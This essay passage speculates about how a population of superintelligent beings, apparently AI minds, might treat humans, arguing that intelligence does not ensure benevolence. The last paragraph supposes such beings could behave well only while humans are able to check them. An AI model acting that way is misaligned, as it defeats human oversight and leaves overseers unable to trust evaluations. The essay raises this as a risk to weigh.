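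We also don't know whether the population would work on Alzheimer's. Its members might not get the disease, or might care more about some problem we have never thought of. Keynes predicted the incomes of his generation's grandchildren better than he predicted what they would do with the money, even though they had the same kind of brain as he did.

Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that such beings would treat us well, although that is the forecast people most want to make. They might know better than we do what would help us, and they would have fewer excuses for harming us by accident, but knowing how to help someone is different from wanting to. Nathan Leopold, a prodigy whom newspapers credited with an IQ of about 200, took part in the murder of a 14-year-old boy in 1924, largely to prove that he and his friend were superior enough to get away with it. This one case shows that a highly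 intelligent person can be cruel, though not that intelligence makes people cruel.

To predict how the population would treat us, we would need to know how its members had treated weaker beings in the past and what they could gain by treating us differently. Even a good record would be less reassuring than usual, because they could easily work out what we were looking for and behave well for as long as we were able to check.
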